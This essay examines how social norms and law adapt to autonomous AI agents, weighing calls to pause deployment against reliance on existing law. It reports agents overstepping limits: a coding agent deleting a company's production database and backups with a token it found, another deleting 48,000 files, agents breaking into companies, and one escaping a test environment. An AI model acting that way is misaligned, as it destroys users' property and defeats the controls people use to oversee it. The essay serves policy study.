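# How Fast Social Norms and Law Adapt to Autonomous AI Agents

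## What it means for norms and law to keep pace

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and taking actions without a person approving each one. Companies and individuals use agents to write and run software, buy things, send messages and manage accounts. Most of the rules for these activities, from professional manners to statutes, date from a time when a person decided on each action. Whether norms and law can adapt as fast as agents spread depends on which rules are counted and the date from which adaptation is measured.

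### A deletion in April 2026

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened next. The agent encountered a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with a single command. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed deletion. The volume held both the live customer data and the backups. The deletion took nine seconds. The outage lasted more than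 30 hours, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026), and on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them. Railway later recovered the data, according to an update from Crane in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

Several rules already covered the deletion. Cursor's standing instructions to the model forbade destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules. These rules were only text given to the model, and nothing stopped the agent from breaking them. Crane calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing". Railway also had a rule, which its system followed. A customer who lost a volume on April 13 asked for help in *Postgres volume lost* (2026), a thread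 on Railway's support forum. An employee replied that a deletion through the API, which programs use to send Railway commands, was immediate and permanent, as the documentation warned. The 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made on the dashboard.

The general law of contract and negligence also applied to the businesses involved, and Crane contacted lawyers. In their accounts, neither Crane nor Railway mentions a rule specific to AI agents that a court or an agency could enforce.

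Railway then changed its rule within days. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that every deletion through the API could now be undone for 48 hours. Crane still maintains that every Railway token had full permissions. Abdelwahab disagrees and lists narrower types that a customer could have chosen, but he concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

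### The kinds of rule

A rule against a deletion like this one could take six forms. A *social norm* is a shared expectation about conduct, upheld by approval and disapproval rather than by courts. Engineers, for example, already expect one another to ask before deleting someone's live data. *Soft law* means codes, commitments and guidelines that set expectations but are not directly enforced by any court or agency. An example would be a joint pledge by makers of coding agents to seek confirmation before any deletion. A *technical standard* is an agreed specification, written by a standards body or by industry, that lets products work together or meet a level of safety. A standard for access tokens might limit each token to the permissions its task requires.

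*Common law* is law that judges make as they decide cases, with each decision guiding later ones. For example, a judge might find a firm liable for *negligence* because it failed to take reasonable care when it left a token with unrestricted permissions within an agent's reach. The firm would then have to pay for the harm. Under *strict liability*, it would have to pay even if it had taken reasonable care. A *statute* is a law passed by a legislature. A *regulation* is a binding rule that a government agency issues under powers given by a statute, through a procedure called *rulemaking*.

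| Kind of rule | Who makes it | What enforces it | What sets its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social norm | People who share a trade, a platform or a place, usually without a formal decision | Criticism, embarrassment, lost reputation or custom | How often people meet the situation and can see others' conduct |
| Soft law | Companies, trade associations, governments, international bodies | Publicity and pressure from customers and peers | How soon the participants agree |
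| Technical standard | Standards bodies, industry groups, sometimes one dominant firm | Products that do not comply fail to connect or to sell | Committee consensus, then the replacement of old products |
| Common law | Judges | Orders to pay damages or to stop | Someone must suffer harm, sue, refuse to settle and get a ruling from a court that other courts follow |
| Statute | Legislatures | Courts, police and agencies | Political attention, a majority, and the date on which the statute takes effect |
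| Regulation | Agencies with power from a statute | Inspections, fines, withdrawal of licences | The wait for that power, then consultation and court challenges |

Norms, standards and law influence one another. When a court decides what reasonable care required, it will look at what careful people in the trade do, so a norm among engineers can become part of negligence law without legislation. A voluntary standard becomes binding once a regulation or contract requires it.

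Railway's 48-hour delay doesn't fit neatly into any of the six rows. One company wrote it and its software applies it, so it took effect for all Railway customers, and only them, on the day of release.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

The *pacing problem* is the claim that technology changes faster than the law and oversight meant to govern it. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, attributes the problem partly to government becoming more dysfunctional and so less able to adjust. The claim assumes that a new technology needs new law, but some people think existing law is enough.

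David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it does or will do harm while they can still change it, and Collingridge thought this was rarely possible. In a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he writes that in a technology's early stages "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". His example was the car, which was easy to alter in 1908, when nobody could foresee what it would do to the air. Control becomes harder because technologies become interdependent, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Other technologies grow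 up around the established one, so changing it means changing them too.

Faster lawmaking would ease the pacing problem but leave much of Collingridge's dilemma in place. Even if legislators could pass a statute overnight, in a technology's early years they would still not know what to put in it. Slow lawmaking also does little damage if the technology stays easy to change.

Because mistakes are certain, Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can discover an error quickly and undo it cheaply. He called this quality *corrigibility*. Genus and Stirling complain that writers who cite the dilemma often overlook his other remedies, such as keeping several technical options open and making a system's performance less sensitive to error. Railway's 48-hour delay is a small example of corrigibility, because the agent may still make the same bad decision but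 the customer can reverse it.

Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that how much to buy depends on how frequent and severe mistakes will be, which Collingridge considered impossible to forecast. Croy's own answer is that our knowledge of most technologies falls somewhere between ignorance and late certainty, so partial forecasts can guide partial precautions. This seems right for PocketOS. Accidental deletion is an old hazard, and Railway had already added a delay to deletions in its dashboard, but nobody had applied the same precaution to the channel that agents use.

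Experience with earlier technologies also counts against the most pessimistic reading of Collingridge. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with about forty years of managing environmental and safety risks in industrial democracies. When a new product did harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant, regulation tended to lag and then catch up. Nuclear power and civil aviation were harder to analyse, but a fairly small number of competent operators ran them and could build in several layers of precaution. The article cautions that catching up counts as success only if nothing collapses irreversibly in the meantime.

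The article lists AI among its harder cases, as a "weakly defined" technology, meaning that one name covers many unlike activities. A rule covering all of them may restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. The term "AI agent" has the same problem, since it includes both a program that edits code and a program that books flights. A mandatory delay on deletions would be sensible for the first but nearly irrelevant to the second.

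### Three measures of time and a fourth question

Cars, aviation, the internet and automated trading each forced changes in norms and law, and any comparison among them needs a common clock. Three measures serve:

- *Time to first rule*: years from the first public use of a technology to the first binding rule made for it.
- *Time to spread*: years from the first jurisdiction's rule to the rule of the median jurisdiction, and to that of the last.
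- *Time to settle*: years from first public use until a general set of rules, including who pays for harm, is in place and no longer seriously disputed.

An invented case makes the differences plain. Suppose that households in a federation of five states start flying kites that generate electricity.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| –25 | An inventor flies a prototype over a private field |
| 0 | Households begin to use the kites in public |
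| 2 | State A requires a permit |
| 6 | Insurers stop covering kites without an automatic brake; within a year the injury rate halves |
| 9 | State B requires a permit |
| 12 | One household in ten owns a kite |
| 14 | State C requires a permit |
| 20 | State D requires a permit |
| 31 | State E requires a permit |
| 38 | A national statute ends a long disagreement among courts over who pays when a kite falls on a neighbour's house |

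The time to first rule is two years, which looks quick, but the rule took 12 more years to reach the median state, C, and 29 to reach the last. The time to settle is 38 years. A newspaper could fairly have praised the federation's lawmakers for their speed in year 3, even though a homeowner with a broken roof could fairly have said in year 30 that the law had still not caught up.

None of the three measures records the drop in injuries, which followed a decision by insurers that no legislature had required. Each case therefore needs a fourth measure, which is whether and when conduct or harm changed. The permits in states A to E might have changed nothing. A rule can also work perfectly where it applies and leave the wider problem unchanged. Railway altered its API within days, but in September 2026 *I broke something* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a different agent, Anthropic's Claude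 Code, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Such reports show that the harm persists, but finding out whether it is becoming rarer per task would also require a count of the tasks that agents complete without trouble.

The measures have biases. Time to first rule counts only rules made for the technology, so a country whose general law handled kites well from the first day would appear never to have responded. Spread and settlement are still under way for a young technology such as AI agents, so any time measured for them can only be a minimum.

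The choice of start date distorts measurements of lag the most. State A's permit came 27 years after the prototype but ten years before one household in ten owned a kite. Croy finds the same problem in Collingridge, who treats the car of 1908 as new but offers no test of newness, so the electric car of 1990 could be a new technology or a late version of an old one. With AI agents, the choice can shift the lag by decades. Trading programs placed orders without a person approving each one long before language models could operate a computer, so the legal response looks much slower if those programs count as the first agents than if coding agents do.

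### Three views and where they part

People disagree about how to respond to AI agents. Some argue that courts, legislatures and agencies cannot adapt in time, so deployment should wait. Others argue that existing general law already applies to agents through the people and firms that build and use them. A third group argues that technical standards, together with rules built into agents and the services they connect to, can fill the gaps in formal law.

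A single incident is not enough to decide among them. Crane blamed the industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards, but most of the remedies he asked for were technical, such as confirmation steps and narrower tokens. In a legal blog post, *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There*, Priebe (2026) concluded that the problem was governance and controls rather than any danger inherent in agents.

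The views rest on different expectations about facts, beginning with how long norms and law took to adapt to earlier technologies. If rules for cars or aircraft settled within a few years, that would weaken the case for waiting, provided the comparison is apt. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research institute RAND, compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It found that governance depended heavily on whether there was consensus on norms and whether there were physical assets to control. Coding agents give inspectors less to visit than nuclear programmes do, because an agent needs little more than an internet connection and a password.

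The speed of courts matters most to those who rely on existing law, because a general duty of care gives an engineer limited guidance until a judge has applied it to similar facts. *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* (Stan, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the law had no clear answer on who is liable when an agent breaks into a company that nobody told it to touch. The case for standards depends on whether anyone will follow voluntary rules they find inconvenient. Railway had a harmed customer and a great deal of bad publicity pushing it to change its API, but a hosting company without either may leave its API as it is. Social norms could make up for slow courts and weak pledges if they form fast enough. The evidence on that has to come from what people expect of agents and of one another when they use them.

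The last disagreement is whether agents differ in kind from earlier software. Abdelwahab's account supports both answers. Railway's API treated the agent's command just as it would have treated one from an ordinary script, and scripts have always been able to delete databases. But a script runs steps that someone wrote, while this agent arrived at the deletion by itself, during a task that did not call for one. Abdelwahab adds that a person who notices a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to carry on, sometimes making matters worse. If that difference is fundamental, rules that rely on a person's hesitation will fail for agents no matter how quickly legislatures adopt them, and past technologies are a poor guide to how long fixing them will take.

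## The view that institutions cannot keep up and deployment should wait

Some people conclude from the pacing problem that AI agents should spread no faster than the rules for them. Much of their reasoning comes from scholars of law and social norms, who mostly favour other remedies. In the autumn of 2026, both campaigners and companies that build the most capable agents proposed slowing the technology itself.

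### The gap between technology and oversight

In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, links the pacing problem to the questions regulators ask. They traditionally ask whether a product is safe and works, but newer technologies also raise privacy and autonomy issues that those questions don't cover.

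Marchant also argues that legislators write statutes as though technology will not change, and that the bodies that can update them are slowing down. In 1990 the US Congress imposed stricter requirements on states the further they exceeded a limit on ozone. In the same statute, Congress directed the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed it in 1997, the requirements no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed. Agencies must produce more and more analysis to defend each rule in court, and legislatures often act only after a disaster. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026), an OpenAI executive giving personal views, similarly predicts that officials will make much of AI policy during overlapping emergencies, such as the rush to fix software flaws that AI systems had just found.

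Marchant's evidence consists mostly of cases like the ozone limit and of specialists in many fields who say that the law lags behind them. This is strong evidence that lag is common, but it does not measure the lag. Marchant also concedes that law can move too early, as when American juries had to judge the safety of silicone breast implants before scientists had adequate data.

Social norms may form too slowly to fill the gap while legislators deliberate. *Shaping New Norms for Artificial Intelligence* (Baronchelli, 2023) argues that AI develops "at a much faster pace than the characteristic time of norm formation". How long a norm takes to form is hard to state in years, because in Baronchelli's model a norm can settle suddenly after a long contest between alternatives.

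Agents might also do harm while obeying every rule. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, considers agents that outperform people at most mental work. Billions of them could make rapid small decisions that are "individually benign but collectively destructive". Suppose millions of people let agents move their savings to whichever bank looks best. Moving one account is lawful and hurts nobody, but if all the agents react to the same rumour within a minute, a sound bank may run out of cash. A negligence claim would be hard to win, because no single customer was careless. Kolt adds that many agents run on a handful of models, which makes them more likely to act alike.

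Kolt also gives the counterargument that law has dealt for centuries with corporations and governments, which are more powerful than any individual and can cause harm on a similar scale. Kolt calls law's record "mixed". The comparison is weaker on speed, since corporations usually make big decisions no faster than people can meet and discuss them.

### From a gap to a case for waiting

A gap between technology and law is not yet a reason to delay anything. The full argument needs five premises:

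1. The abilities of agents, and the number in use, change substantially within months.
2. Binding rules take years, and norms form too slowly to stand in for them.
3. In the meantime agents do damage that nobody can undo.
4. Nobody can speed up the making of rules enough to close the gap.
5. Preventing the damage is worth the benefits lost by waiting.

If all five premises hold, deployment should slow to a pace that institutions can match. The pace of agents and the pace of rules are facts that people can measure. Whether lawmaking could go faster is also a factual question, but the answer is partly a forecast. The last premise is a value judgement, though it also depends on how large the damage and the benefits are.

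The premise that the damage is permanent holds for some harms and not others. PocketOS got its data back, but a leaked medical record cannot be made private again. *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026 by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, is about a far larger loss, that of humanity's control over its own future. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for future systems that might escape human control than for a coding agent with too many permissions.

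Marchant and Kolt both accept part of this argument, but neither concludes that deployment should wait. Marchant thinks history makes it very unlikely that anyone will slow a technology with great economic or military value, and so prefers to speed up the law. Marchant's suggestions include specialised courts and *sunset clauses*, which make a statute expire on a set date so that legislators have to review it. Kolt proposes *legal alignment*, which means designing agents to follow legal rules and principles, and calls it "reckless" to wait patiently for a solution.

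Faster lawmaking has its own dangers. Baronchelli warns that hurried rules often fail to serve their purpose, citing a British law of 1865 that required a person with a red flag to walk in front of every self-propelled vehicle and lasted 31 years. Kolt fears that if AI systems drafted the rules, the rules could change so quickly that people would no longer know what the law was.

In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone had a credible way to make them safe. Kolt judges that society has not rejected them, which suggests that any delay will have to come from a deliberate decision by governments or companies.

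### How fast agents improve and spread

The claim that agents change within months has good support. OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates how often the company's agents finished research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Results varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's staff decided which tasks to hand over, so part of the rise may come from their choosing better. Even so, few legislatures could draft, debate and pass a statute in those seven months.

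Use is harder to measure than ability. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, estimates how much agent work all the AI chips sold to date could do. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, which means it doubled about every five and a half months. If that rate continued, capacity would grow almost a hundredfold in the time it took to write a three-year rule, though Epoch expects growth to slow. Capacity is also only an upper limit on use, since chips can stand idle or do other work.

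A rule can keep working as agents multiply but fail as they become more capable. A mandatory delay on deletions works as well for a billion agents as for a thousand, although more customers would ask for their data back. An agent clever enough to get around the delay would make the rule out of date. OpenAI's figures on success are therefore more troubling for slow lawmakers than Epoch's figures on capacity.

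### Limits on capability

Governments or companies could slow the technology instead of speeding up the law. Cincinnati voters rejected an early version of this idea in 1923, a measure that would have required every car to have a device capping its speed. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

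In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) reported on November 23 that Jakub Pachocki had proposed a voluntary version. The limits would apply to the whole industry, with *perplexity* as a shared measure. Companies would commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage of N *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and, before each one, assigns probabilities to what might come next. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came i-th, then:

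loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. Companies measure perplexity after *pretraining*, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, so it doesn't reflect the next stage, *reinforcement learning*, in which the model practises tasks and receives feedback.

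Altman and Brockman backed the idea in their statement of November 30. They would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and would require a company to show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each threshold. They say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the statement leaves out where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

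Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but listed drawbacks to using loss as a limit, mainly that it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a combined measure of capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

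Kaplan also expects companies to respond to a limit in unwelcome ways. A company could easily change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. Or it could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce behaviour that departs from human intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

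Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, share the worry about gaming, though they consider a slowdown urgent. They point out that an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. They still support a perplexity limit as part of a larger scheme, and they think a numerical limit is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

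In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models whose weights anyone can download and found that those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast over time as the best open models (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. A success rate that doubled in seven months would then take at most about fourteen, which is still a short time for a legislature.

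Better measures have been proposed. Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) likewise gives how much development work AI does, and progress in monitoring AI, at least as much weight as the usual measures of performance.

Campaigners want a more direct halt. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported that month. The suit relies on California's existing law against unfair business practices and cites the companies' leaders on the danger of their technology. If courts are as slow as Marchant thinks, the suit will also fail to keep up with the technology unless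 a judge orders a halt early in the case.

### Rivals and the cost of delay

A company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from an isolated test environment, and called the pause "a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing perplexity figures also gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

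Shared rules need someone to check that they are followed, and Baronchelli doubted in 2023 that anyone could enforce a halt on research that takes place behind closed doors. Anthropic has since offered a partial answer in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations, who would verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The plan covers only Anthropic, and a company in a country that wants the most capable AI for its own security might refuse such evaluators. OpenAI describes countries as having a growing stake in these systems. Baronchelli also recalls that in May 2023 OpenAI called for public oversight of AI and two days later threatened to leave Europe if regulation went too far.

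Waiting also postpones benefits. Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and mention scientific discovery, new treatments and defence against cyberattacks. AI systems found the software flaws that Ball describes, and disclosing those flaws gave defenders a chance to fix them. Supporters of limits can reply that a cap on new models would leave existing ones available for this work.

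That reply exposes a weakness in the case, because existing agents would also keep deleting files and moving money. The deletion at PocketOS involved a model already on sale in April 2026, and a bank run caused by agents would not need a better one. Limits on training address a future loss of control. Slowing the agents already in use would require restricting what customers may connect them to, which none of these proposals does.

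A pause also helps only if companies and lawmakers use the time well. Lorica reports that Anthropic fears companies would spend it finding better ways to train models, so abilities could jump as soon as the limit lifted. Lawmakers, meanwhile, would have little new experience to learn from, which is Collingridge's dilemma. Keeping agents away from live systems would have protected PocketOS, but Railway might then have left its API unchanged. A narrower delay would apply only where an agent's mistakes are hard to reverse.

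## The view that existing general law is enough

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Gregory Dickinson (2026), who teaches law at the University of Nebraska, argues that AI agents rarely need new rules, contrary to what the case for waiting assumes. Dickinson thinks that contract, property, fraud and *tort* (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence) already cover new technology, and that statutes aimed at one technology often do harm. Dickinson agrees with Marchant that legislatures and agencies are slow, but draws the opposite conclusion, that since they cannot keep detailed rules up to date, they should seldom write them.

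### Wonder, fear and legislation

Dickinson describes a cycle in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then pass laws to restrict it. The Catholic Church welcomed the printing press as a "divine art". After Protestants used it to spread their ideas, the Church required approval for new books and drew up a list of forbidden ones. In 1899 a Brooklyn newspaper warned that magazines were causing "brain-rot". In 1954, after a psychiatrist blamed comic books for juvenile crime, the US Senate held hearings and publishers adopted a strict code to avoid regulation.

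Most of these fears were about ideas, but elevators injured people, which makes them a closer comparison with agents. A New York department store installed the first passenger elevator in 1857 but later removed it because customers preferred the stairs. Judges mostly applied ordinary negligence law in elevator accident cases, but legislatures also passed detailed statutes. In 1901 Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

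Dickinson's own footnotes make this history less favourable to general law. In 1895 a Wisconsin court rejected an injured person's claim against an elevator manufacturer because the two had no contract. Some of the special statutes required safety clutches, which stop a falling car. General law covered elevators from the start, but it could leave someone injured by a badly made elevator with no claim against the maker. American courts adopted strict liability for defective products only in the mid-twentieth century, about a hundred years after the first passenger elevator.

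### Old rules and new machines

General law defines a wrong by what someone did and the harm that followed, so the tool seldom matters. "Fraud is still fraud," as Dickinson puts it. ChatGPT once falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Defamation law requires a defendant who published the statement and was at fault, but it has never required a human author. In 1983 a Georgia court applied libel law to a phone book that had misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". By the same reasoning, an AI company is liable if a defective design produced the falsehood, or if the company learns of it and keeps publishing it.

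A false countdown timer on a shopping site is also an old trick in a new form. Here Dickinson relies partly on the Federal Trade Commission Act, a 1914 statute that bans unfair or deceptive business practices of every kind. The view therefore allows statutes, as long as they are general.

Cases are harder when nobody can tell why a machine did what it did. Dickinson imagines a self-driving car that swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hits another vehicle. The cause could be the code, the training data or several systems interacting. Dickinson suggests that courts could:

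- leave the loss with the victim, who can insure against it;
- hold the manufacturer strictly liable;
- use *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which presumes carelessness when an accident of that kind normally happens only through carelessness, as when a barrel fell on a passer-by from a flour dealer's window in an English case of 1863;
- adopt a standard proposed by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI system is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for everyone, human or machine, who does the same task.

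All four build on existing law, but they make different people pay, and Dickinson does not choose among them. Until courts do, manufacturers and victims cannot know who will bear the loss.

### The costs of legislating early

Dickinson's case against special statutes begins with the economist Friedrich Hayek's problem of knowledge. Good rules for self-driving cars would depend on engineering, local roads and how much risk people in each place accept. That knowledge is scattered among individuals, who may not know their own preferences until they have to choose. After at least a century of interest in the question, scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful, and Dickinson doubts that legislators know more about generative AI than scientists know about drinking.

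The companies that understand a technology best tend to help write its rules, and may shape them in their own favour, which economists call *regulatory capture*. In 2018 California's legislators rushed through a privacy act to head off a ballot measure, relying partly on language from lobbyists. Large firms could afford to comply more easily than small ones. But Dickinson concedes that the act expanded users' rights, so it did some good despite being compromised.

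Detailed statutes also become outdated. Dickinson's main example is the US computer-crime statute of 1986, whose wording came to expose employees to possible liability for checking personal email at work. Dickinson therefore prefers open-ended duties, such as driving at a reasonable speed, to precise rules, such as a posted limit. Precise rules take more work to write, but open-ended duties take more work to apply and make court decisions harder to predict. Dickinson admits that most drivers prefer the posted limit, and a company that runs agents might also prefer precise rules.

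### The law of the horse

The argument that existing general law is enough is at least as old as the commercial internet. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a conference of internet-law specialists that their subject made no more sense than a course on the law of horses. Many cases concern people who buy horses or get kicked by them, but he thought students learn more from studying contract and tort. He expected his knowledge of computer networks to be out of date within five years, "if not five months", and thought legislative errors were most common when technology is "galloping forward".

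Easterbrook did not think existing law was good enough, though, and proposed making rules clearer and creating property rights, for instance in domain names, so that people could bargain. One of Easterbrook's complaints is evidence against Dickinson. The general doctrine of fair use governed whether researchers could photocopy articles, but the Supreme Court split four to four over a photocopying case in 1975. Twenty years later another court was still divided over photocopying, even though everyone understood the technology.

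Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, replied that four things regulate conduct: law, social norms, markets and *architecture* (the physical world or, online, software code). A shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, so a ban on selling pornography to children mostly works in shops. The same ban works badly online, where nobody can see the customer. An unchanged rule can therefore have different effects when the architecture changes. For example, online shopping depends partly on a person glancing at the total before paying, and a company that hands its purchases to an AI agent may remove that step.

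The legal scholar Richard Epstein defended legal constancy for its own sake in "The Static Conception of the Common Law" (1980), published in *Change in the Common Law*, a special issue of the Journal of Legal Studies. In a passage Dickinson quotes, Epstein writes that tastes and conduct can vary "within a persistent set of legal rules". Dickinson adds that static law need not be stagnant. Bray (2025), in *The Concept of the Common Law*, explains that judges combine constancy with change by developing the law while acting as if they were only discovering law that already existed.

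### How bad precedents might disappear

Judges can keep law up to date only if something steers them towards good rules. Hayek's knowledge problem seems to apply to them as well as to legislators. In a survey of the field, the economist Paul Rubin cites an argument that judges cannot calculate the efficient rule, just as central planners cannot run an economy.

In 1977 Rubin and the legal scholar George Priest each proposed a mechanism that does not need wise judges. A bad rule costs people more than a good one, so they have more reason to fight it in court. Courts therefore reconsider bad rules more often. Suppose that in any year a court reconsiders a bad rule with probability b and a good one with probability g, and that each time it has an even chance of switching. A bad rule then lasts 2/b years on average and a good one 2/g. In the long run:

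share of time under the good rule = (2/g) / (2/g + 2/b) = b / (b + g)

If b is 0.3 and g is 0.1, the good rule is in force 75% of the time, even though the judges decide by coin toss, and a bad rule lasts a little under seven years on average. If b is 0.03 and g is 0.01, the share is still 75%, but a bad rule lasts about 67 years. So the theory can be right about where the law ends up and still be of little help to people who need an answer soon.

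The mechanism can also produce inefficient rules. *Common Law and Statute Law* (Rubin, 1982) accepts that parties with a strong interest in a rule may win whether or not their victory is efficient. An AI company that expects a thousand similar claims has more reason to fight for a favourable precedent than a customer who expects only one claim. *The Rise and Fall of Efficiency in the Common Law* (Zywicki, 2002) notes that scholars have used the same litigation pressure to explain both the common law's early efficiency and its later drift away from it. Rubin's survey also reports the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's objection that judges see a biased sample of disputes. With AI agents, judges would see the expensive failures but few of the successful purchases.

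Courts may still be harder to capture than legislatures. *The Social Consequences of Common Law Rules* (Epstein, 1982) argues that most interest groups concentrate on legislatures and agencies because they have far more to gain or lose there. But if less money usually depends on judge-made rules, those rules may also do less to change how companies behave.

### Whether there is time

Slow correction matters less if agents also spread slowly. "AI as Normal Technology", a framework associated with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offers hope that they will. It explains AI's effects by how people and organisations adapt to it as well as by what it can do. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) apply the framework to lawyers in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* and expect slow adoption. They write that better models have not yet made legal products more reliable, because firms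 need time to change how they work and to train people. They add that licensing rules hold back some uses, and that judges and clients can only read so fast.

Epoch's figures on capacity for agent work point the other way, if use has grown at a similar pace. Law is also an unusually protected trade, whereas PocketOS needed no licence to give a coding agent access to its systems. A few fast adopters can do damage while the average firm is still deciding whether to use agents.

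Slow adoption of AI by lawyers and judges also has both advantages and drawbacks for a view that relies on courts. Curl and colleagues expect that if AI produces a flood of legal work, judges will take longer or delegate more. More than 70% of defendants in American debt-collection suits already lose by default because they never respond. No judge weighs their arguments, so a bad rule can survive unchallenged.

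It can take years to work out how an old rule applies to new software. Plaintiffs sued LegalZoom, a company that automates routine legal documents, under existing bans on unlicensed legal practice in cases that span 2011 to 2024. A Missouri case ended in a settlement and a North Carolina one in a consent judgment, so neither resolved how the bans apply to such software more broadly. Curl and colleagues consider it unclear how the same bans apply to AI tools.

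### An agent buys the wrong flour

A hypothetical purchase illustrates what general law can already settle. A bakery tells its AI agent to restock the bread flour at no more than $30 a sack. The bakery normally buys 20 sacks. The usual flour is out of stock, so the agent picks a blend containing soya and orders 200 sacks at $25 each to get a bulk discount. The wholesaler's software accepts the order, charges the bakery $5,000 and ships the flour.

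Under contract law, the bakery is probably bound by the order. Courts generally judge agreement by outward conduct, and a reasonable seller would see a normal order from the bakery's account, even though nobody at the bakery intended the purchase and nobody at the wholesaler read the order. The bakery might avoid the contract if the wholesaler knew, or had reason to know, that the order was a mistake. A longtime salesperson might have phoned about an order ten times the usual size, but the wholesaler's software had no instruction to check the order history it held. A judge would have to decide whether a company has reason to know everything in its database.

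The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, only partly fits AI agents. The bakery would have to pay for a human employee's order if it had authorised the purchase or led the wholesaler to think it had, and an employee who exceeded that authority might owe the bakery for the loss. The usual approach treats software as its user's tool, so the bakery must answer to the wholesaler as if it had placed the order itself. But the bakery can't recover its loss from the AI agent, which has no money and can't be sued. The agent's intentions wouldn't help a judge either, but the judge could still ask what a sensible buyer would have understood by "restock the bread flour", which surely excludes soya.

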